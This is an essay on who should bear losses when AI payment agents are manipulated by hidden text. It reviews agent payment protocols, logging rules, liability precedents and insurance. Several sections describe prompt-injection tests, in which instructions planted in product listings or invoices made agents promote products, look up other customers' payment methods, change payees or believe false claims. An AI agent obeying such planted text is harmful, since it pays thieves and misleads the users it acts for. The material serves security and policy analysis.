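Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, addresses the narrower problem of telling approved agents from unknown bots. Visa tells developers that an approved agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to confirm that the request is authentic and unaltered. VentureBeat reports that the agent also indicates whether it is there to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and can include payment details. Nobody can reuse an old signed request, according to *Securing agentic commerce* by Cloudflare, the internet company that worked on the system with Visa. But a manipulated agent still has its key, so its requests pass the same checks.

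Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, developed with Google, comes closer to providing the evidence needed to resolve a dispute. It combines the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one record, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. The published specification is a draft, and is meant to provide evidence that an agent stayed within the scope its user gave it. This would settle the shirt dispute, because the record would show both the instruction not to buy and the purchase. It would be less useful to a plumber whose only instruction was a spending limit.

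### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid mandate is good evidence of who approved which limits. Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a mandate cannot prove that the agent interpreted the customer's preferences correctly or was free of outside incentives.

AP2's specification describes verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, and they do show the cart and the approval screen. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the signed mandates leave out the product descriptions, messages and search results the agent also read. The signatures on a purchase are valid even if the agent was manipulated into making it.

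AP2's designers accept in their security document that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" (quoted in Louck, Dvir and Stulman, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, 2026). They rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

### Testing AP2 with planted text

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) tested an early version of AP2 with a shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials with the instruction and in none of the 10 without it. The test used only one shopping task, and an agent might not buy the product it ranks first.

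Even in this experiment, it was not always obvious what had influenced the agent. In six of the 10 trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the shopper wanted. In the other four, the promoted product partly fitted the request, so the hidden instruction's effect was harder to establish. Fragments of the instruction appeared in the agent's output only once. The cause would be even harder to identify for an investigator who had not planted the text.

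Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the unmodified sample software for version 0.2. They put three kinds of text in merchants' listings and ran the sample agents on their default models, Google's small Flash-Lite models.

| Planted text | Success rate | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 cases | The agent's request to the wallet |
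| An instruction to change the cart, price or payee | 56% of 50 cases | The signed cart, which differs from the listing |
| A false claim, such as that the cheaper product is discontinued | 73.3% of 90 cases | None in the signed records |

These rates come from the last of several rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. The third row also used a newer model than the other two. With the older model, the false claim worked in only 23.3% of cases. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%, so some models resist this attack well.

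The limits in AP2 worked when they were filled in, but the sample agent for customers who are present leaves them empty. When Louck and colleagues applied the protocol's own checks to manipulated purchases, a list of allowed payees blocked all 634 payments that the planted text had redirected. This is encouraging for the invoice case, where the only problem is the wrong account number. However, the researchers applied the checks to recorded results and did not attack an agent that already had these limits.

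Manipulation through false claims is much harder to prove. The researchers' own defense compares the signed cart with the listing, and it accepted all 68 carts that such claims had produced because each contained a real product at its displayed price. If a planted review led an agent to choose a poor dishwasher, the signed records would look just as normal.

### Evidence that would settle the $900 case

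| Evidence | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate or original instructions | The customer and the agent provider | Whether the customer limited who could be paid |
| The invoice file and the text the agent extracted from it | The customer's email service and the agent provider | Whether the hidden line was there and reached the agent |
| The log of tool calls (the agent's commands to other software) | The agent provider | Whether the agent opened the invoice and then entered the new account number |
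| The model version and settings | The agent provider | Which system an investigator should test |
| The payee check | The customer's bank or payment software | Whether a name warning appeared before the payment |

If an invoice manipulated the agent with white text, both the file and the text extracted from it are necessary as proof. A person who opens the file won't see the white text, and the extracted text alone doesn't show that it was invisible. The log also has to cover the minutes before the payment, because a log that starts with the payment order leaves out the invoice.

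In the invoice case, the account number is strong evidence of manipulation, because an agent is very unlikely to produce a thief's account number by accident. If the number appears only in the hidden line, that line almost certainly caused the payment. Manipulation is harder to prove in the dishwasher case, because the agent might have chosen the same machine without the planted review.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

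An investigator could give the agent the same material again and see what it does, but one rerun proves little. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Louck and colleagues note that the Gemini and Claude interfaces offer no fixed seed, a setting that would make the random choices repeatable. In their test of Google's consumer assistant, the premium model identified the planted claim as an attack in one trial, but followed it in 11 of the other 12 trials on the same page. The provider may also have updated or retired the model by the time of the dispute.

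The model's response also depends on how the text reaches it. The assistant rejected one false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page. An investigator who pasted the invoice into a chat window could wrongly conclude that the text was harmless.

Many reruns, with and without the planted text, are more informative. Suppose the agent chooses the poor dishwasher in 60 of 100 runs with the review and 20 of 100 without it. If the review never makes the agent less likely to choose that machine, the chance that it caused a given purchase of the machine is

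(60 − 20) / 60 = 67%.

That would meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the agent chose the machine in 40 of the 100 runs without the review, the chance would be only 33%, and the customer would probably lose. The planted text therefore has to at least double how often the agent chooses the machine.

Reruns can be cheap. Louck and colleagues ran 1,440 cases on each of eight models for a total of $7.35, or about 0.06 cents a run. At that price, 200 runs would cost about 13 cents, although larger models and longer tasks cost more. Most of the money would go to obtaining the records and paying someone to interpret them.

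### What if the customer planted the text?

Proving that someone manipulated the agent doesn't prove that the customer was innocent. A customer could email their own agent an invoice with a friend's account number hidden in white text, then claim a refund after the agent pays the friend $900. The logs would show that a real prompt injection caused the payment.

The bank would need different evidence, such as where the email came from, whether the customer knows the holder of the receiving account, and whether the customer removed a payee limit shortly before the payment. Similar claims from strangers would help an honest customer, because a customer probably didn't write an invoice that also reached 200 other businesses.

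Aviv and colleagues consider dishonest users in their analysis of AP2, such as one who supplies information for a transaction and later disputes it. A user who runs the agent on their own computer controls its memory and could alter the log before anyone asks for it. A log on the provider's servers is harder for the user to fake, but the provider may have a reason to hide a failure.

Merchants face a simpler version of this fraud, in which the customer says that the agent "went rogue". Worldpay warns that merchants can't challenge this claim without evidence linking the purchase to an instruction, and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. The problem is real, though Worldpay has a commercial interest in raising it because it sells tools for detecting agents.

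To deter this fraud, the bank has to report the pair or close their accounts as well as refuse suspicious claims. If it only rejects the claim, the friend still has the $900 and can return it, so the pair has lost nothing by trying. Card payments offer less opportunity for this fraud, because a chargeback takes the money back from a colluding merchant. The customer and merchant profit only if the merchant has already emptied its account, leaving the acquirer with the loss.

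### Should the law require logs?

The AP2 specification does not set rules for keeping or retrieving evidence. UCP (2026), the documentation for a shopping standard that works with AP2, says companies may need to verify mandates months later, but a stored mandate is of limited use if the provider has deleted the log. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days could lose the evidence before the real supplier asks for its money. Providers should therefore keep logs for at least as long as the customer has to make a claim, usually 13 months in the UK.

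The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority and keep records that others can audit. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records, which the shirt dispute lacked.

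A duty to keep logs needs a penalty, or a provider could discard the damaging ones. One option is to presume that a missing log would have supported the other side. US federal courts can do this with lost electronic records, but only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. A stronger rule would apply the presumption whenever a provider could not produce a log that the law required it to keep. The presumption should also apply to customers, for example if they refuse to release the relevant part of the log. Applying it to a bank when another company controls the records would be less fair, unless the bank could recover its loss from that company.

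Independent adjudicators could then examine the evidence without a lawsuit. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service and the card networks already do this for other payment disputes. AP2's documentation suggests that a network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint. To decide whether an agent was manipulated, the adjudicator would also need the log and someone able to run the tests. A shared adjudicator could also notice the same hidden text in many claims.

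The main objection is privacy. An agent that pays bills may also read medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to any logging. Keeping all of this for 13 months would create an archive that hackers would want to steal and companies might be tempted to use for other purposes. The payment standards, by contrast, are moving toward sharing less data. AP2 shows each company only the part of a purchase it needs, and in Verifiable Intent no participant sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*.

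Logging only the tasks that end in a payment would meet much of this objection. The provider could encrypt the log and send the bank just its hash when the agent pays. If the customer later makes a claim, the provider would release the part about that payment to an adjudicator, who could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the log since. The hash cannot show that the log was accurate when it was made, and even a short extract may reveal something private. But it is reasonable to ask a customer who wants $900 back to let an adjudicator read the invoice.

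## Who should bear the loss?

Economic theory and the history of payment fraud both suggest that a customer whose agent was tricked should bear only a small part of the $900 loss. Dividing the rest between the customer's bank and the agent provider is harder, because each has a defense worth paying for but may not pay for it if the other bears the loss.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

Much of the theory comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970. Courts usually asked who was at fault for an accident. Calabresi proposed that the party who could have avoided it most cheaply, called the cheapest cost avoider, should pay whether or not it had been careless. Pardolesi and Tassone write in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimize the sum of three costs. Primary costs are the harm itself and the cost of preventing it.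 Secondary costs depend on how widely the loss is spread, and tertiary costs are the costs of running the system.

All three matter for the invoice. A payee check might prevent the fraud, which is a primary benefit. Losing $900 may cause a household to miss a rent payment but would barely affect a bank with a million customers, so the loss does less damage if the bank bears it. A rule that needs $600 of expert evidence to decide who pays $900 is a bad rule, even if the experts get the answer right.

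Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied similar ideas to consumer payments in 1987. Their three aims were to spread losses, reduce them and assign them cheaply. Facciolo quotes their conclusions in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* (2008). If only the bank can reduce the loss, it should bear all of it. If the consumer can also reduce it, the two should share it, with "a relatively low limit on the consumer portion". They wanted fixed shares so that nobody would have to argue about who had been careless.

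Ronald Mann, another scholar Facciolo discusses, thought that existing rules put most losses on the companies that run payment systems because only those companies can improve the technology. Consumers who expect a full refund still have some reason to be careful, since getting one is a nuisance. For example, they may have to wait for a new card and change their automatic bill payments (Levitin 2015).

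These writers were thinking of a consumer and a bank. With an AI agent, a third party that usually isn't a bank controls much of the technology.

### What each defense is worth

Some invented numbers show how the theory works. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a hold, that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's $900 payments goes to a thief, for an expected loss of 90 cents a payment. The agent provider can add defenses that cost 20 cents a payment and stop 60% of frauds. The bank can check the payee for 10 cents a payment and stop 50%, including half of those the provider misses. The customer can review each payment, which takes $2 worth of time and stops 90%.

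| Defenses in use | Cost of defenses | Remaining fraud loss | Total per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Provider's only | $0.20 | $0.36 | $0.56 |
| Bank's only | $0.10 | $0.45 | $0.55 |
| Provider's and bank's | $0.30 | $0.18 | $0.48 |
| Customer review only | $2.00 | $0.09 | $2.09 |

Customer review stops the most fraud but is the worst option, because even a perfect review would cost $2 to prevent a 90-cent loss. A rule that makes customers bear the loss so that they check every invoice would therefore either fail to make them check or waste their time.

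Reviewing only the risky payments can be worth the cost. If 1 in 50 payments to new accounts is fraudulent, the expected loss per payment is $18. The two companies' defenses reduce that to $3.60, and a $2 review would prevent another $3.24. So the customer can sometimes be the cheapest cost avoider, provided that the software asks about the right payments.

The answer also depends on how common fraud is. If only 1 in 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the expected loss would be 9 cents, and neither company's defense would be worth its price. However, much of the real cost of a defense is fixed. A company that has trained its model to resist manipulation can use it for a thousand payments or a billion, so the cost per payment is probably lower for a large provider.

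### Who would pay for the defenses?

The cheapest arrangement in the table uses both companies' defenses, but putting the whole loss on one company may not lead both to install them. If the bank bears the loss, it will install the payee check, because spending 10 cents saves it 45 cents. The provider loses nothing when its agent pays a thief, so it has no direct reason to spend 20 cents on its own defenses, and the total is 55 cents. If the provider bears the loss, it installs its defenses but the bank doesn't install the payee check, and the total is 56 cents.

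The companies could fix this with a contract. Once the bank has its payee check, the provider's defenses would save the bank another 27 cents a payment. The bank could pay the provider between 20 and 27 cents of that to install them, and both would gain. Such a contract is easy to imagine between a large bank and OpenAI, but harder between thousands of banks and hundreds of small providers.

With these numbers, splitting the loss equally wouldn't give both companies a financial reason to add their protections. If the provider has already installed its defenses, the payee check prevents 18 cents of loss. The bank's half of that is 9 cents, less than the 10 cents the check costs. If the bank already has the check, the provider's defenses would save the provider 13.5 cents and cost it 20. Each company would rather rely on the other. No other split works either, because the bank would have to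 bear at least 56% of the loss for the check to pay for itself, and the provider at least 74% for its defenses to do so, which adds up to more than the whole loss.

A better rule makes a company bear the whole loss if it lacked its own defense, and splits the loss only when both defenses were in place. A bank without the payee check would then face 36 cents of losses, compared with 19 cents if it installed the check (10 cents for the check and 9 cents for its half of the remaining loss). A provider would face 45 cents without defenses and 29 with them, so both companies would install their defenses.

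Under this rule, someone must decide which defenses count and update the list as attacks change. Otherwise, a provider could add a cheap filter that stops nothing and call it a defense. But it is easier to check whether a bank compared the payee's name with the name on the account than to reconstruct why a language model did something.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

Cash machines provide an early test of what happens when customers or banks bear the loss. Banks and customers disputed who should pay when a customer denied making a withdrawal but the bank's computer showed that someone had used the right card and PIN.

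*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared how the United States and Britain handled disputed withdrawals. An American court had accepted a customer's word over that of the bank's experts, and federal rules then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems could be wrong. They told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

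The American rule attracted some false claims, which cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year. But Anderson argued that it also gave banks a reason to invest in security technologies such as cryptography and video cameras. Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, adds that fraud losses per person were higher at British banks, even though the technology was similar in the two countries.

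British banks also learned less about their own failures. Staff turned complaints away, and nobody kept central records of them. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, and then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a cash machine weekly for 50 years would have a problem.

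Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit, and two countries are a small sample. The point about records is still persuasive and applies to agents. There are very few documented losses from manipulated agents, and banks that treat every payment a manipulated agent makes as the customer's own have little reason to count them.

But the company most like the British banks of 1992 is the agent provider. Those banks ran the cash machines, and the provider runs the agent system, holds the logs and can tell customers that the agent followed its instructions. Today's bank doesn't run the agent and never sees the invoice.

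### The chip-card liability shift

In card payments, the shop and the card issuer each have a defense against fraud. *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (Douglass, 2009) describes the same problem there as in the worked example. When a customer paid in a shop, the card issuer usually bore any fraud loss, so the shop had little reason to look closely at the card. Online, few issuers pushed their customers to sign up for password checks, because these would have shifted the loss from the shop to the issuer.

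In October 2015 the card networks changed the rule for losses from counterfeit cards in American shops. Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but they work only if the issuer provides them and the shop has a terminal that reads them. According to Wagman, under the new rule the side that had not adopted chips bore certain counterfeit losses.

The networks didn't require anyone to upgrade. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, think this was a strength because shops knew their own risks better than a regulator did. A chip card cost about $2 to make, compared with pennies for an old card, and a new terminal cost roughly $500 to $1,000. A shop that expected $5,000 of counterfeit losses would buy the terminal, while a café that expected $50 could keep its old one and accept the risk.

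The same approach could work for agents. A provider whose agents buy data for a few cents at a time could skip an expensive system for verifying payees and bear the rare loss, while a provider whose agents pay invoices would probably install it.

The chip-card rule also addressed only part of card fraud. Cooper and Zywicki cite an estimate that counterfeit cards caused 45% of credit card fraud losses, while fraudulent purchases made without the physical card caused 38%. A chip doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen number into a website. Similarly, a liability shift based on payee checks would help with the $900 invoice, but not with a planted review that leads an agent to buy a poor dishwasher from an honest shop.

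### Can companies settle this themselves?

Card networks wrote the chip-card rule privately, and some scholars think private rules are best. Cooper and Zywicki assume that a network will choose the mix of defenses that maximizes its value, and they see little evidence that the market has failed. In *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (2008), Richard Epstein and Thomas Brown argue that no single party is likely to be the cheapest cost avoider for card fraud. Several parties therefore have to coordinate, and Epstein and Brown doubt that an outside public body could manage this better than the parties themselves.

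Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, disagrees, arguing that a card system has too many participants for them all to bargain. The most powerful party therefore writes the rules and often puts losses on those least able to leave, such as small shops, even if they can do little to prevent fraud. Levitin also defends the federal limits on cardholders' losses, which did not require the networks' agreement.

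The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules for agents' payments that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks, and thinks new legislation may be unnecessary. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and credentials, where everyone gains from compatible systems, but badly for liability, because every company involved "would prefer the loss to land somewhere else".

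I find Levitin and Wagman more convincing here. Even if a card network chooses efficient rules, no single network covers all of an agent's payments, which can go by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The agent's provider may not have agreed to the rules of any of these systems. Customers don't usually have a say in the rules either. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the association's symposium, but the resulting white paper is the association's own summary, and the association doesn't claim that it represents a consensus.

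### Should the customer pay?

Several American banks besides Wells Fargo have taken this position. *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), a news post by the British web agency Digital Royalty, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November 2026 that customers were responsible for what an outside agent did in their accounts. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned in October about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

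The banks have a reasonable case for making the customer bear the loss. The customer chose the agent, gave it the login and set the spending limit, and the bank may have had no say in any of this. If the bank pays, it will recover the cost through fees, partly from people who have never used an agent. A rule that the customer pays is also very cheap to run, since nobody has to prove anything.

It does little to prevent fraud, though. In the worked example, the customer won't spend $2 to avoid an expected loss of 90 cents, and neither company has to spend anything, so the total cost stays at 90 cents. Customers might push providers to improve by choosing safer agents. A provider that spent 20 cents on defenses would save its customers 54 cents a payment, and could charge for that. But most customers can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Published tests use such different methods that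 even experts struggle to compare the results.

Making the customer bear a small share of the loss is easier to defend. Douglass worries that cardholders who never lose anything will become careless, and suggests that a larger deductible might reduce fraud, but doubts that legislators or card networks would accept one. If the customer bears the first $50 of each loss, and 1 payment in 5,000 goes to a thief with both companies' defenses in place, the customer loses an average of 1 cent a payment. That is too little to justify reading every invoice, but it might persuade someone to spend five minutes setting up a list of approved suppliers.

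The customer's share of the loss could also depend on whether they let the agent choose whom to pay, a distinction Arzu Abbasova draws in the RUSI commentary. A customer who ignores a clear offer to limit payments to known suppliers has taken an easily avoidable risk and could fairly bear more of the loss.

### Should the bank refund it?

The bank could treat the manipulated payment like one made with a stolen password. Facciolo favors applying rules like those for credit cards to all payments by individuals and small businesses. This would be much better than present law for an American plumber with a business account.

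Moore applies the argument to the kind of fraud closest to the $900 invoice, in which criminals email a business a fake bill. Most victims have never seen the trick, but banks have seen it for years and can look for unusual patterns in their transaction data. Moore concludes that banks are the cheapest cost avoiders for this fraud.

As evidence, Moore sorted crimes reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries usually bear the loss. In 2023, reported losses were $628 million for crimes where they do and $11.5 billion for crimes where they don't. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of liability, because people whose bank has refunded them have less reason to report to the FBI, and investment scams, the largest category, take far more from each victim than card fraud does. The trend is more informative, since these differences existed throughout. From 2021 to 2023,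 losses fell by about a third in the first group and rose by over 70% in the second. Criminals may have moved to frauds that banks had less reason to stop, but there are other possible explanations, such as a boom in fake investments.

Moore also describes losing $789.99 to a fake PayPal request. Moore reported it the next evening, and PayPal opened a case and closed it 18 minutes later because Moore had made the payment. PayPal's messages that evening didn't suggest calling the bank, though the payment would not clear for more than another day. A PayPal employee later gave that advice, but by then it was too late to stop the payment. This is only one case, but it shows how a company that bears none of the loss can neglect an easy chance to prevent it.

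Bank refunds are simple for the customer and spread the loss widely. A bank can also protect itself by refusing agents it doesn't trust, which gives providers a reason to improve. But it might refuse all agents except those of a few large companies, shutting out small providers with good security. The bank would also struggle to detect a false claim, such as one from a customer who planted the hidden text, unless it can get the provider's log.

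Moore concedes that a money-transfer company may not be able to stop fraud cheaply if it doesn't know what a payment is for. A bank that receives a routine $900 order from an agent is in a similar position, although it can see that the account number is new.

### Should two banks split it?

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator made the sending and receiving banks split losses equally when scams deceive people, and fraud then fell most at the firms that had received the most fraudulent payments. Extending the split to deceived agents would be simple because the banks already have the procedures and wouldn't have to settle whether the customer "authorized" the payment.

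Only the receiving bank can investigate who opened the thief's account and freeze the money. An equal split is flawed because each bank gains only half of what its own defenses save. Britain's results show that gaining half works much better than gaining nothing, but a bank that let the thief open an account with obviously false documents should pay more than half of the loss.

Under an equal split, a single burst of fraud could also be very expensive for a small payment firm. The split doesn't cover cards or blockchains, so fraudsters could write their hidden text to direct agents to use those instead. It also requires nothing of the agent provider. In the worked example, the sending bank might install its payee check, but the provider's defenses would remain unused.

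### Should the agent provider pay?

According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York said at a November 2026 banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider chooses the model, decides whether a payee list is on by default and holds the log. It can also do more than any other party about the hidden text.

The attorney's test would be hard to apply to the invoice. If the customer said "pay any invoice under $1,000", the provider can argue that the agent did exactly that. A clearer rule would make the provider pay whenever an outsider's text changed the payee or the amount, however the customer worded the instructions.

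Wagman says the loss could fall on the user, the provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and wants a rule set in advance, for example one based on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Wagman would also give agents a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants has a conflict of interest its customers can't see. Such a provider might work hard to keep its agent from paying thieves but do little about planted reviews that increase merchants' sales.

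Full liability could be expensive for a provider. Suppose a business pays $20 a month for an agent that makes 40 payments a month of $900 each. If only the provider has defenses in place, those defenses and the remaining losses cost 56 cents a payment, or $22.40 a month. The provider would have to raise its price, limit what the agent can pay, or pass some of the loss to the company that made the model.

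A small provider might not survive a single attack. If it has 1,000 such customers, its revenue is $240,000 a year, but one invoice that fools every customer's agent would cost it $900,000. It would go bankrupt, and most customers would get little back. It might also spend too little on defenses, because it can't lose more than it has. Some customers run free software at home and have no provider.

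The bank can protect the customer from this by paying the refund first and then claiming the money from the provider. British law already gives banks a similar claim against payment initiation providers. A customer will rarely sue over $900, but a bank that has refunded that amount to 3,000 customers has a claim for $2.7 million and the staff to pursue it. The bank would bear the loss if the provider failed, so it has a good reason to check a provider's finances and security before accepting its agents.

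### Could an insurer or a fund pay?

Wagman points out that once a rule assigns a risk to someone, an insurer can price it. Insurance would then depend on a liability rule, not replace it. In the worked example, the remaining loss with both defenses is 18 cents a payment. If an insurer adds 40% for expenses and profit, a provider could insure against that loss for about 25 cents a payment. The insurer could charge less to providers with better security, which would reward defenses that customers can't see.

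Many businesses have crime insurance, but it may not cover payments made by a tricked agent. American courts have disagreed about whether it covers payments that staff send because of a deceptive email. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), criminals persuaded an oil company to send a supplier's payments to a new account. A federal appeals court held that the policy's computer fraud coverage didn't apply, because the email was only incidental to payments the company had authorized. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court held that similar coverage did apply when fraudsters disguised their emails as coming from a senior executive. Hidden text that controls an agent looks more like computer fraud than the emails in either case, but an insurer could argue that the business authorized its agent to pay. A business that uses an agent should ask its insurer to confirm in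 writing whether its policy covers such payments.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, while others sell special coverage for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. A manipulated payment may not meet that condition. If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks, as its provider predicted, it has performed as expected even when one of the remaining attacks gets it to pay a thief.

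Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently. A house fire in one city rarely causes one in another, but a scammer could use one invoice to fool 100,000 agents built on the same model, causing $90 million in losses in an afternoon. An insurer would probably cap its payout for a single attack, leaving the provider to cover the rest of the largest losses.

A compensation fund could cover what insurance doesn't, including losses above a cap and the losses of a bankrupt provider's customers. A levy of 18 cents on each payment would cover the expected losses in the example. But a flat levy charges careful and careless providers the same, so no provider gains much by improving. The fund should charge more to providers whose agents pay thieves more often, or recover its money from companies that lacked the required defenses. It would also need large reserves or government backing from the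 start, because the first big attack might come before the levies had built up.
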